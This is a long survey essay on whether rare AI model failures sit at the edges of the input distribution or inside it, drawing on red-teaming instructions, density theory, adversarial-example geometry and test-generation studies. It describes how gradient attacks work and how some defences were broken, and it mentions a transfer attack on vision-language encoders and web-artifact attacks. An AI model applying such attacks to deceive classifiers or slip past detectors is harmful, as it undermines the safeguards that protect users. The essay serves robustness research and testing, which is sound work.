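# Whether rare model failures lie at the edges of the input distribution or inside it

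## What it means for a failure to lie at the edge or inside

Red teaming is the deliberate search for inputs that make a system misbehave. AI developers use it to draw harmful or wrong answers out of a model before the public does. Engineers who test software or structures have older methods for much the same job. All of these testers have to decide where to look, because failures are rare and there are far too many possible inputs to try them all.

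A common way to look for rare failures is to test strange inputs, such as very long messages, odd encodings, extreme values, or requests unlike anything in the training data. This assumes that failures are concentrated near the edges of the range of inputs a system receives, and that the middle is comparatively safe. If so, testers should spend little effort on ordinary inputs. But testers who wrongly rely on this assumption will still find real failures, and may miss most of the ones that users run into.

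### Who holds the assumption

The idea that failures lie at the edge appears most plainly in advice to testers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) lists boundary seeking and generating edge cases among the aims of red teaming a model. It also recommends that red teams ask, during design, what happens when a system meets edge cases or runs outside its intended parameters. *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, a Singapore guide from the AI Verify Foundation, advises testers to modify real data until it stretches the model's limits, and to have generative models write "hard-edge examples" such as corner cases and traps. Even here the idea of an edge is loose, since the suggested modifications include typos and paraphrases, which ordinary users produce all the time.

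Other guidance is broader. Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI* recommends covering the full range of ways people will actually use a product, as well as less common but possible uses. Microsoft reminds its customers that benign use of a language model can produce harmful output, as adversarial use can.

Practitioners often talk about limits, but mostly about limits on a model's behaviour rather than the edges of its input distribution. In *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who were attacking language models in December 2022 and January 2023, and made "limit-seeking" the first of five characteristics that define the activity. The interviewees' favourite metaphor was a fortress with walls to get around, followed by an object that an attacker pushes about and backs into a corner. They had in mind the limits set by a model's makers,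 and one participant described red teaming as getting the model to do something its creators did not want. A person may be able to cross such a limit with an ordinary sentence.

The largest review of red-teaming instructions, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026), gives the assumption little support. It covers 228 works, 38 on manual and 190 on automated red teaming, and finds thirteen dimensions along which the instructions vary, from length and subject area to pay, but how unusual the inputs should be is not among them. The review reprints some real instructions. Anthropic's set workers the goal of making the AI "behave badly" and offered sample topics, one of which was simply to ask for help with a bank robbery. Meta's steered workers away from extremes by telling them to avoid openly offensive wording and messages that were too short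 or too long, with a cap of 30 words. A study of automated attacks, *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), starts from the premise that failures may be rare, sensitive to context and spread over many categories of threat, without placing them at the edge of the input distribution or inside it.

So there is little evidence that red teams commonly assume failures lie at the edges. A couple of guides come close to saying so, but their wording could mean several different things, and none of these works measured how many red-teamers make this assumption.

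Still, the instructions testers receive can affect their results. Feffer and colleagues rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 versions and had one attacking model launch 22,500 attacks using them. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not, but the examples came with particular templates, so other features of those templates may explain part of the gap. A team told to search the edges will report failures there, so its report is poor evidence that failures are rarer elsewhere.

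### Inputs, distributions and failures

An input is whatever the system receives at one time, such as an image, a row of numbers, or a prompt. The input distribution describes how likely each input is, and the term can refer to several distributions. The training distribution is the source of the examples the system learned from, and the test distribution is the source of the cases its developers measure it on. The deployment distribution, which software engineers call the operational profile, describes the inputs people actually send. An input is out-of-distribution if it comes from a different distribution than the reference one, so the term has meaning only relative to a specified reference.

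When inputs are continuous, the chosen distribution P usually has a density p(x), which is the probability per unit of volume near the input x. The support of P is the set of inputs that P can produce.

Natural data occupy a very small part of the space of possible inputs. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) shows this with Squiggles, which are artificial drawings of curves, 60 pixels by 60. Filling in the 3,600 pixels at random would almost never produce a curve. A set of parameters determines each drawing, and varying them moves the image along a thin surface inside the space of all possible pixel values. Such a surface, which has fewer dimensions than the space around it, is called a data manifold. Kindermans and Staats wrote the generator, so they can usually tell whether an altered image has left the manifold. Nobody has the generator for photographs,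 and lens distortion and file compression also leave traces, so it is very hard to say whether a slightly altered photograph still counts as natural.

The failure set F contains all the inputs on which the system fails, and the failure rate P(F) is the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution P causes a failure. F depends on the system and on the rule for what counts as failing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a stricter judge that flags borderline answers yields a higher harm rate for the same model. F does not depend on P, so a change in who uses the system can multiply the failure rate without changing F.

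A failure region is a connected patch of F, and an interior pocket is a failure region among ordinary inputs. These definitions suit a system that always gives the same answer to the same input. But chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so one prompt can fail on some tries and pass on others. According to *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026), red teams neglect this randomness as a source of failures because they mostly search over prompts.

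### Four senses of "edge"

Testers use "edge case" to mean at least four different things, and an input can fit one of these meanings without fitting any of the others.

A failure at the edge may involve an input of low density, which the distribution can produce but puts little probability near. It may also involve an input outside the support, which the distribution never produces, like a colour photograph in a system that only ever receives black-and-white scans. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) gives a reason to doubt that the two are easy to tell apart. One would expect two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and SVHN (house numbers), to have no image in common. Yet adding any Gaussian noise, however slight, to either collection makes its density positive for every possible image. No image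 is then outside the support, so an image can be at the edge only by having low density.

Programmers often use "edge case" to mean an extreme value of one variable, such as the longest string a field accepts or the highest temperature a sensor can report. Such an input can be as common as any other. The date 31 December has the highest month and day numbers a date can have, but it occurs as often as 14 June. If a billing system handles a similar number of invoices every day and crashes on 31 December, the crash is an edge case in this sense, even though the input has ordinary density in the input distribution.

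The edge can also be a true class boundary, the place in input space where the correct answer changes. In Squiggles, the task is to say whether a curve crosses itself, so a curve that only just crosses itself lies close to the boundary. To measure how close an image was, Kindermans and Staats changed its parameters in the direction that seemed most likely to change the correct label, recomputed the label, and recorded the smallest of nine distances at which it flipped. The label flipped at the smallest distance for about 6% of regular images and 53% of the images their classifier got wrong.

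That is good evidence for an edge effect in this sense, and it comes from a classifier that was trained on 66 million images and was right 98.75% of the time. The distances to the boundary are upper bounds, since moving in a better direction might have flipped the label sooner. But a curve that barely crosses itself is not necessarily an unusual input. The same generator draws it, and about one image in seventeen is that close to the boundary.

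A classifier's own boundary, where its answer changes, can differ from the true boundary, where the correct answer changes, and errors arise wherever the two differ. Finding errors near the classifier's own boundary may only mean that its answers change from right to wrong nearby, as they do around any failure region that has correct answers next to it. The claim that errors lie close to the true boundary is about the difficulty of the question, and it could have turned out false.

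### A failure among 1,000 coordinates

A small calculation shows that two of these senses can differ widely. Suppose an input consists of 1,000 numbers, x₁ to x₁₀₀₀, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The system fails when x₁ exceeds 4 and works otherwise, so its failure rate is about 3.2 in 100,000.

Along the first coordinate, a failing input is plainly extreme. Its density is another matter. The density of the whole input is the product of 1,000 bell curves, and its logarithm is

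log p(x) = −½(x₁² + x₂² + … + x₁₀₀₀²) − 500 log(2π),

which depends on the input only through its squared length, the sum in brackets. Each squared coordinate averages 1, so the squared length of an input averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of √2000, or about 45.

In a failing input, the other 999 coordinates are distributed as usual and add 999 to the squared length on average. The first coordinate, given that it exceeds 4, has an average square of 1 + 4φ(4)/P(x₁ > 4), or about 17.9, where φ(4) is the height of the bell curve at 4. Failing inputs therefore have an average squared length of about 1,017, which is 17 more than the average for all inputs. This lowers their log-density by half that amount, about 8.5. Log-density has a standard deviation of about 22 across inputs, so failing inputs are on average only about 0.4 standard deviations below the mean. Roughly 35% of all inputs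 have a lower density than an input with that average length, so a low-density alarm would have to flag about a third of all inputs to catch the typical failure.

The number of dimensions hides the failure. If x₁ were the only coordinate, the failing inputs would all fall in the least dense 6 in 100,000, and a tester who searched there would find a failure half the time (the other half of those inputs lie below −4). With 999 more coordinates, the random variation in their sum masks the effect of x₁.

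High density doesn't show that an input is ordinary either. The density peaks where all the coordinates are zero, but practically no input lands near that point. Le Lan and Dinh cite the Gaussian Annulus theorem, according to which nearly all the probability of a normal distribution in D dimensions lies close to a sphere of radius √D, here about 31.6. An input with x₁ = 4.01 and zeros everywhere else fails, yet its density is higher than that of practically any input the distribution will produce in use.

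Some researchers have therefore replaced density with typicality. An input is typical if its log-density is close to the average, neither much lower nor much higher. This measure correctly makes the zero input an outlier, but most of the failing inputs in the example are still typical.

### Why density depends on the coordinates

Low density has a deeper problem as a definition of "edge": the ranking of inputs by density changes when someone describes the same inputs in other coordinates. Let f be an invertible change of coordinates. The density of an input in the new description is

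p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det J(x)|,

where J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f, and its determinant measures how much f stretches volume around x. Density rises where f squeezes points together and falls where f spreads them apart.

In the 1,000-coordinate example, suppose we replace x₁ with its percentile u, the fraction of the normal distribution below it. Then u is uniform between 0 and 1, and the system fails when u exceeds about 0.99997. Every value of u has the same density, so failing inputs now have exactly the average log-density. Suppose instead we leave x₁ unchanged up to 4 and compress the range beyond 4 by a factor of a million. This raises the log-density of failing inputs by 13.8, more than the 8.5 they lacked, so they now have a higher log-density than the average input. Neither change of coordinates affects the system or the inputs its users send, and the system still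 fails 3.2 times in 100,000.

Le Lan and Dinh proved that a change of coordinates can give points almost any density. Suppose a distribution has positive density throughout a convex space, and we assign each point a score. If the scores vary continuously and stay above some positive minimum, then some continuous, invertible change of coordinates makes the density of every point equal its score. Their construction changes only one coordinate.

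Density still depends on the choice of coordinates even if we allow only those in which the data follow a fixed, familiar distribution, such as the standard normal. The paper's second result shows that, in two or more dimensions, one can pick any regular point and any outlier and exchange their densities without changing the distribution as a whole. The construction first transforms the data to make the density uniform, then swaps the two points with a rotation about their midpoint that fades with distance.

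The authors grant that nobody scrambles data like this in practice, but they argue that data reach a model through transformations that nobody chose with anomalies in mind, such as the response of a camera sensor or the shrinking of an image to a standard size. They also built an example in ordinary colour values. Nearly all of its pixels are close to black, and a few are pure white and stand out immediately. But the white pixels occupy a cube of colour space with a thousandth of the volume of the black one, so their density is just as high. A perfect density model accepts the white pixels and flags a shade of dark grey that a viewer would hardly notice.

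The other senses of "edge" depend to different degrees on how the inputs are described. An invertible change of description does not affect whether an input belongs to the support. Whether the input is extreme in one variable depends entirely on which variables someone chose to record. The true class boundary stays the same, but distances to it change, so Kindermans and Staats had to choose a space to measure them in and used the parameters of their generator.

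A change of coordinates preserves two quantities. One is the probability of a region, which is why the failure rate did not change in the example. The other is the ratio of two densities at one point, because the stretching factor cancels. To use the first, a tester has to divide up the inputs beforehand, and to use the second, the tester has to name a second distribution for comparison. A tester can therefore say that a prompt is far more common in deployment than it was in training without specifying coordinates, but has to specify them to say that the prompt has low density.

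Text is discrete, so each prompt has a probability and the formula above does not apply. The arbitrariness returns when we decide which prompts count as the same. Le Lan and Dinh mention tokenization (splitting text into the pieces a model reads) and even the choice of language as decisions that merge or separate inputs with the same meaning. Judged as exact strings, almost all fifty-word messages are unique and nearly everything people send to a chatbot is extremely rare, even though many of those messages ask for help with an email.

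### Ordinary for whom

Changing the reference distribution can turn an edge case into an ordinary one even when the coordinates stay fixed. A plainly worded request for instructions for making a poison is unusual among all the messages a general-purpose chatbot receives, but very ordinary among harmful requests. Training text is a third possible reference distribution. It includes novels and toxicology manuals that discuss poisons at length, but seldom in the form of a user's request. Other inputs are common in training text but rare in chatbot messages. For example, software licence headers appear very often in code on the web, but few people send one to a chatbot on its own.

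The choice of distribution also changes the failure rate. Suppose that one message in 10,000 is a harmful request, that the model wrongly complies with one in a hundred of those, and that it never fails otherwise. Its failure rate is then 1% over harmful requests and one in a million over all traffic. Someone who says that such failures lie "at the edge" may mean only that harmful requests are rare, which nobody disputes. The dispute is over whether the harmful requests that succeed are unusual among harmful requests.

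Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) encountered this dependence in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They wanted to estimate the probability that a model's answer reaches a given level of severity, for instance that it runs to an enormous length, so they had to build a distribution over prompts. They draw a random vector from a normal distribution and map it to a sequence of points in the token embedding space of a second language model, the surrogate. They take the token nearest to each point, join the tokens into a text, and send that to the model under test. If r scores the severity of the answer and τ is the threshold, they estimate P(r ≥ τ) for prompts made in this way.

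Changing the surrogate changes the prompts, and therefore the estimated risk for the same model. Across ten models with downloadable weights, the estimates varied substantially with the prompt distribution. Eshra and colleagues present the figures as controlled measurements for comparing models and warn against reading them as rates in deployment. They also note that a red team shifts its sampling towards prompts that cause failures, so it learns where and how a model fails but loses track of how probable those prompts were to begin with.

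Kaur likewise argues that a harm rate depends jointly on the model, the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat the testers have in mind and how they sample. Changing any of the last four can change the rate even if the model stays the same. A test result predicts behaviour in deployment only if the test inputs represent the deployment distribution, and there is no particular reason to expect a set of adversarial prompts to do so.

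### Where the rate is highest and where most failures occur

People who argue about whether failures lie at the edge often have two separate questions in mind. The first is what fraction of the inputs in a region cause failures. The second is what fraction of all failures occur in that region. The region with the highest failure rate may not have the most failures, because it may receive very few inputs.

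The 1,000-coordinate example has failures both at the edge and inside. The 1% of inputs with the lowest density fail about 2.4 times as often as inputs in general, which gives some support to the view that failures lie at the edge. But these inputs account for only about 2.4% of the failures, so a tester who checked only them would miss the rest.

The Squiggles experiment shows the same split, with a much stronger edge effect. Kindermans and Staats's figures imply that their classifier erred on roughly one image in ten within the smallest measured distance of the true boundary and on fewer than one in a hundred farther away, yet 47% of its errors were in the farther group. We can't answer either question from a red team's list of successful attacks unless the team also recorded how many attempts it made in each region and how often real users' inputs fall there.

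## Failures that appear when an image leaves the data manifold

When Kindermans and Staats changed the pixels of their curve drawings by amounts that are very hard to see, their classifier's accuracy fell from 98.75% to 12.86%. Errors like these are the strongest evidence that failures lie at the edge of the input distribution, meaning outside its support.

### How a gradient attack works

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a system get it wrong, without changing the right answer. Two research groups independently found in 2013 that even very accurate neural networks can be fooled this way. Under the usual definition for images, an alteration δ to an image x with true label y produces an adversarial example for a classifier f if f(x + δ) ≠ y and the size of δ is at most a set limit ε. Some researchers measure the size of δ by the largest change to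 any pixel value. Others use the straight-line distance between the two images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

An attacker who has the network's weights can find δ with the same calculus that trained the network. Training calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, a number that grows as the network's answers get worse, and adjusts the weights to lower it. A gradient attack keeps the weights fixed, calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the loss, and adjusts the pixels to raise it. It repeats this step, shrinking the total change back to ε whenever it exceeds that limit. The attack in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) took up to 40 steps from each of five random starting points, and stopped as soon as the network's answer changed.

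A simplified case shows why tiny changes are enough. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values, the number in a CIFAR-10 photograph. The weights all have the same size w but differ in sign. If we change every value by ε in a random direction, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by √3072, or about 55, times εw. If we instead match each change to the sign of its weight, as a gradient attack does, the score moves by 3,072 times εw, about 55 times as far. Real networks are not linear, but the comparison suggests why a tester who adds random noise to images can miss errors that a gradient attack finds at once.

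### The codimension argument

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) gives a geometric explanation for why these errors survive training. Suppose the data lie on a k-dimensional manifold M inside a d-dimensional input space. The codimension, d − k, is the number of independent directions that lead off the manifold. In the curve drawings, 1,200 parameters determine 3,600 pixels, so the codimension is at least 2,400.

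A classifier can do well on a test set by being right only on the data manifold M, but to withstand every attack of size ε, it has to be right at every point within ε of M. These points form a tube that has the full d dimensions, however few dimensions M has. The training images all lie on M, so they don't directly determine the network's answers in the rest of the tube.

An obvious remedy is adversarial training, in which developers attack the training images and train the network on the results. At best this makes the network right within a ball of radius ε around each training image. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that, for a small enough ε, the share of the tube that n such balls can fill is at most

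[π^(k/2) Γ((d−k)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1)] × ε^k n / vol(M),

where vol(M) is the k-dimensional volume of the manifold and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For a fixed number of images, this share shrinks towards zero as the codimension grows.

For a flat two-dimensional sheet, with training points on a grid just fine enough for the balls to cover the whole sheet, the bound simplifies to π/d. In d = 1,000 dimensions, the balls fill at most about 0.3% of the tube around the sheet. For a flat 20-dimensional sheet in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 photograph, the bound is about one part in 10²⁰.

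High codimension leaves room for errors off the data manifold, but whether they occur depends on how the classifier extends its answers there. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell studied a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point and so extends correct labels straight outwards from the manifold. They proved that in some settings it needs exponentially fewer training points than ball-based training to be right throughout the tube around the manifold. They also trained networks to distinguish two circles in a plane, of radius 1 and 3, and added dimensions in which every data point had the value zero. The networks became steadily easier to attack as the codimension rose, while a nearest-neighbour classifier still labelled the attacked points correctly.

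### The dimpled manifold model

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) describe how networks behave off the data manifold. They picture the data as a horizontal sheet in the middle of a cube, with patches of red and blue examples arranged like a chessboard. When they trained a network on data of this kind, its decision boundary lay almost flat along the sheet, passing just below the red patches and just above the blue ones, rather than forming the vertical walls one might expect between the colours.

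They explain this shape by following the boundary through training. It starts in a random position, say well above the sheet, so the network classifies everything on the sheet as blue. Correcting the misclassified red examples pulls the boundary down towards them, while the blue examples exert no pull because they are already classified correctly. By the end of this first phase, which is usually fast, the boundary clings to the sheet. In a slower second phase, training presses shallow dimples into the boundary so that each patch ends up on its correct side. The network also learns to change its confidence steeply in the vertical direction, so shallower dimples are enough.

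An attacker can then change the answer by moving an image a very short way up or down. Across the boundary lies a vast region of pseudo-images (the paper's term), which the network classifies as guacamole, for example, though they look nothing like it. The model also explains why the alterations look like faint noise. A step at right angles to every natural variation in the data is spread thinly over thousands of pixels and need not resemble the target class.

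The evidence for this model is strongest in low dimensions, where Shamir and colleagues could draw the boundary after each stage of training and see both phases. With CIFAR-10 they could only measure the average distance from test images to the boundary, which fell during the first few passes through the training data and then fluctuated. But a random boundary in so many dimensions starts out close to the images, so the fall is weaker evidence of clinging than the drawings are.

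They also attacked classifiers of natural images while restricting the direction of the changes. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and reconstructs it. Attacks that had to leave this approximate manifold needed only slightly larger changes than unrestricted ones, while attacks that had to stay on it needed much larger changes. The changes on the manifold also made visual sense. For instance, to turn an aeroplane into a bird, the attack coloured the plane and shortened its wings.

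A rival explanation comes from a 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT, which Shamir and colleagues retell in a simplified form. The MIT group attacked every training image and labelled it with the attack's target, so that slightly altered cats were labelled guacamole and vice versa. A new network trained only on these mislabelled images correctly classified a good share of unaltered test images. The group concluded that natural images contain patterns that predict the class but that people cannot see, and that attacks work by changing these patterns. Shamir and colleagues reply that both networks would end up with similar dimpled boundaries, and they consider the two accounts compatible. The difference still matters for where failures lie, because if Ilyas and colleagues are right, an attacked image may be outside the support even though the patterns that fool the network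 are common in ordinary photographs.

### Attacks on and off a known manifold

Kindermans and Staats used their generator to compare failures on and off the manifold. They ran one attack on the pixels and another on the generator's parameters. The second attack can only produce drawings the generator could have made. After each parameter change, they recomputed whether the curve crossed itself.

The pixel attack, at a straight-line distance of 0.15, cut accuracy to 12.86%, while the most harmful parameter attack left it at 94.8%. The two distances are in different units, so we can't compare equal amounts of change. However, Kindermans and Staats tried nine sizes of parameter attack and reported the one that did the most damage. Larger changes did less harm because they often turned the drawing into an easier one.

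The attack on the pixels worked on almost any drawing, however obvious the right answer, while errors on the manifold tended to occur near the true class boundary, as the classifier's ordinary mistakes did. Drawings from successful attacks on the parameters were closer to that boundary than typical drawings, but not as close as the ordinary mistakes.

They also retrained the classifier on drawings with random noise added to every pixel. The noise was typically 32 times as large as the attack, so the attacked images lay well within the new training distribution. Accuracy under the attack on the pixels rose to 92.84%, and most of the remaining errors were again close calls. This improvement is good evidence that the original errors came from images leaving the manifold, and it shows that developers can move the edge of the distribution by changing the training data.

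However, the gradient attack caused far more errors than random noise of the same size, even though both kinds of altered image were equally likely under the noisy training distribution. Some failures can therefore lie inside a distribution and still be very hard to find by sampling from it.

These results depend on unusually favourable conditions. When Kindermans and Staats trained on about 33,000 drawings instead of 66 million, the classifier was right on only 89.35% of unaltered drawings. When they doubled the width and height of the images and the size of the attack, the noise-trained classifier was right 88.52% of the time under attack. Training with noise had also helped other researchers much less on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

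Stutz and colleagues obtained similar results with letters. They generated images of A to J from 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, rotations and other distortions, so they too knew the manifold. For each adversarial example, they searched for the nearest image the generator could have produced, and it was almost always the original. The attacks had therefore left the manifold at nearly a right angle. They found the same with EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, although they could only approximate its manifold from neighbouring images.

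Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples on the manifold, as other researchers had done in a task with two concentric spheres, but these were much harder to obtain. They regard them as ordinary generalization errors, meaning mistakes on new inputs from the distribution the network was trained for. To test this, they varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. Attacks on the manifold succeeded less often as the test error fell, but the success rate of unrestricted attacks hardly changed unless the network had been through adversarial training. More data of the same kind therefore reduces failures inside the distribution but does little about those outside it.

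Failures off the data manifold matter to different people than failures on it. In EMNIST, certain background pixels never vary, so if an attack changes them, the resulting image has probability zero under the data distribution. Such images don't add to the failure rate for users whose inputs follow that distribution, but they matter when someone is trying to cause a failure.

### Invalid images from automated test generators

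Software engineers have built tools that automatically search for images a network gets wrong. Many of these tools also try to raise neuron coverage, the share of the network's neurons that the tests activate. If failures are plentiful off the manifold, the search can easily return images from there, and the developer then has to separate real faults from meaningless pictures.

In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) measured how often test-generation tools produce invalid images. They ran three tools on eight networks that read handwritten digits or house numbers. The validity check was a variational autoencoder, a generative model that gives a low score to images unlike its training data. On average, 42% of the generated tests were invalid, but the rate depended heavily on the method. All the images from DeepConcolic failed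 the check. With DeepXplore, pasting small patches over handwritten digits gave more than 90% invalid images, while blacking out small squares gave less than 1%.

The invalid images also made the testing look more thorough than it was. In 72% of comparisons, they achieved at least as much coverage as the valid ones. In one case, 100 valid tests activated 69% of the neurons, and adding 100 invalid ones raised the figure to 81%.

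A low score from an autoencoder doesn't always mean that a picture is meaningless, however. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, count an image as valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the task. They put the output of five generators before 220 human assessors and two automated validators. The validators passed 84% of the images and agreed with people 78% of the time, but some of the disagreements were extreme:

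| Generator and task | Valid according to the two validators | Valid according to people | Valid images that kept their label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, handwritten digits | 35% and 35% | 81% | 92% |
| DLFuzz, handwritten digits | 37% and 85% | 100% | 99% |
| Sinvad, handwritten digits | 97% and 100% | 100% | 58% |
| Sinvad, house numbers | 100% and 100% | 90% | 9% |
| DeepJanus, house numbers | 0% and 1% | 61% | 9% |

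DeepJanus drew house numbers in black and white. The images were out-of-distribution for two validators trained on colour photographs, but most were readable. One of these validators follows the method of Dola and colleagues, so some of the images they counted as invalid may have been readable too.

Sinvad searches within a generative model's own space of images, so its output looks realistic. But the last column of the table shows a different problem: its changes often turned the digit into another one, so the network's changed answer was not an error. On house numbers, only 9% of its valid images kept the original label. DLFuzz, which adds faint noise to pixels, kept the label in 99% of valid handwritten digits. So a tool that leaves the manifold finds real errors on pictures that no camera would take, while one designed to stay on it can cross the true class boundary and report errors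 that aren't there. Riccio and Tonella conclude that the pixel-changing tools are more relevant to security testing than to functional testing. They used only 100 images per tool for each digit task, all starting from the digit 5.

Discarding out-of-distribution failures may also help repair networks. *Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing* (Berend, 2021) added an out-of-distribution detector to existing test generators. On CIFAR-10, the detector removed up to 55.44% of the failing tests. Networks retrained on in-distribution failures were 10.05% more accurate on a separate set of failing tests than networks retrained on randomly chosen failures. Retraining only on out-of-distribution failures lowered accuracy by 54.62% on average.

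In the same CIFAR-10 run, the detector also removed 61.81% of the tests that the network had passed, so the two percentages give no sign that failures were especially concentrated out-of-distribution. They don't give a failure rate either, because the tools keep only some of the passing tests.

Newer generators can avoid many validity problems. *DILLEMA* (2025) used language models and diffusion models (which build images by gradually removing noise) to alter existing images, and people gave the expected label to 299 of 300 randomly sampled results. The tested classifiers still mislabelled many of the generated images, which suggests that they make errors on images people easily recognise. However, no single automatic check has replaced human judgement. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) found that comparing pixels and comparing higher-level features each add information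 the other lacks, and its method still includes human judgement.

### Defences that look for departures from the manifold

If adversarial examples are off the manifold, a defender should be able to detect them or move them back onto it. Several groups built defences on this idea, using generative models to map each input to the nearest natural-looking image. Kindermans and Staats report that other researchers defeated these defences. Stutz and colleagues reviewed the field in 2018 and found that attackers had broken many defences of all kinds, and that only adversarial training had been shown to work well in practice.

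Kindermans and Staats blame the failure of these defences on poor approximations of the manifold, rather than taking it as evidence against the off-manifold explanation. A good model of natural images is very difficult to learn, and an attacker can exploit any gap between the model and the real manifold. Their experiments support this view for drawings of curves. It is harder to test for photographs, because checking whether attacked images leave the manifold requires the same kind of approximation that the failed defences relied on.

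### Evidence from current models

Small changes to pixels still cause errors in recent systems. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) presents an attack that makes a vision-language model, which answers in text about images, describe a military tank as an ambulance. The attack targets the vision encoder, which turns the image into numbers for the language model. An attacker can prepare the image on an openly available model and use it against any product with the same encoder.

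Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give a newer form of the dimension argument in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They estimated the dimension of the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class. To do this, they repeatedly adjusted random noise until the network was at least 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat, then estimated how many dimensions the resulting images spanned. For a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, the images spanned about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, while natural images of one class spanned about 10 by the same measure. For CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, they spanned more than 135,000 of 150,528, and a prompt of random letters gave much the same result as a meaningful one.

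A set that fills nearly every dimension passes close to almost any image, so an attacker needs to change the image only slightly to reach it. In a simplified model with 3,072 dimensions, the expected squared distance from a random image to a random ellipsoid fell from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension rose from a low value to the full 3,072. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional confident sets were harder to attack, but even the most robust networks had confident sets with far more dimensions than natural images have.

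This is a correlation. Part of the measured dimension may also come from the method, because random noise already varies in every direction before the search begins. Still, Salvatore and colleagues show that a network can be confidently wrong about a huge number of images that no user would send.

*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines embeddings, the lists of numbers that a vision-language model uses to represent its inputs. The embeddings of attacked images lay farther, on average, from those of randomly chosen clean images than the embeddings of other clean images did. Detectors based on such distances worked well across several models, even against attacks designed to evade them. This supports the off-manifold view, though for embeddings rather than pixels. The result still needs independent testing, because other researchers have broken many earlier defences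 with new attacks.

Attackers have learned to stay closer to natural images. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for human evaluation of adversarial images, covers a 2023 method that maps a picture into a diffusion model's internal space and searches along a low-dimensional surface there. Other attacks use things that are common on the web. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (2025) searched image-text datasets for symbols and scraps of text that often appear with a certain class, then added them to unrelated pictures. The text could mislead the model without naming the class. Because the model had learned the association from its training distribution, an image with such a symbol in the corner can fool it without any faint noise being added.

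## Failures inside the training distribution of image classifiers

Most gradient attacks push an image off the data manifold, so their success doesn't show how often a classifier fails on images its training distribution could have produced. To study those failures, researchers need a distribution whose density and support they know exactly. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built one from two spheres.

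### Two concentric spheres

Each input is a point in n-dimensional space on one of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The network must classify which sphere the point is on. The two spheres are equally likely, and the density is uniform over each. Neither surface has a border where the support could end. Every point is exactly 0.3 from the other sphere, so all inputs are equally close to the opposite class.

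Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on, using 50 million points in 500 dimensions. The network made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. They then ran a gradient attack that rescaled the point after every step to keep it on its own sphere, so the training distribution could have produced every point the attack tried, and the right answer never changed. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18. That is very close in this space, where the nearest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

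A two-dimensional slice through the centre of the spheres shows two circles. In slices along random directions, the network's decision boundary ran between the circles, but in a slice through two of the worst errors, the network misclassified the entire outer circle. Such slices are so rare that a tester who samples at random will almost never find one.

A simpler network makes it possible to work out where the errors are. Its answer depends on whether the sum

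α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

exceeds 1, where z is the input after a rotation and the coefficients α come from training. The network is right everywhere if every coefficient lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones, yet 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside this range. On a typical point of the inner sphere, each z² is around 1/500, so the sum is close to the average coefficient, and the coefficients that are too large offset those that are too small. The network fails only on points that have unusually large coordinates in directions where the coefficients are wrong. Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰.

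These failures have the same probability density as every other input. They are edge cases in the sense that they are extreme along certain directions. Those directions depend on the network, so a tester who doesn't know its coefficients can't tell in which direction to change an input.

When Gilmer and colleagues trained this network on a constant supply of new points, all 500 coefficients ended up in the right range and it had no errors. In another run, they started it with perfect coefficients, but after 1,000 training steps an attack could find errors. Training lowers the average loss, which can fall even while the worst errors grow.

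### How close the nearest error has to be

Gilmer and colleagues also proved that a small error rate is enough to put errors close to typical points, whatever network makes them. Let p be the accuracy on the inner sphere, E the set of errors there, and d(E) the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. Then d(E) is at most roughly

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because 99% of a bell curve lies below 2.33 standard deviations above its mean.

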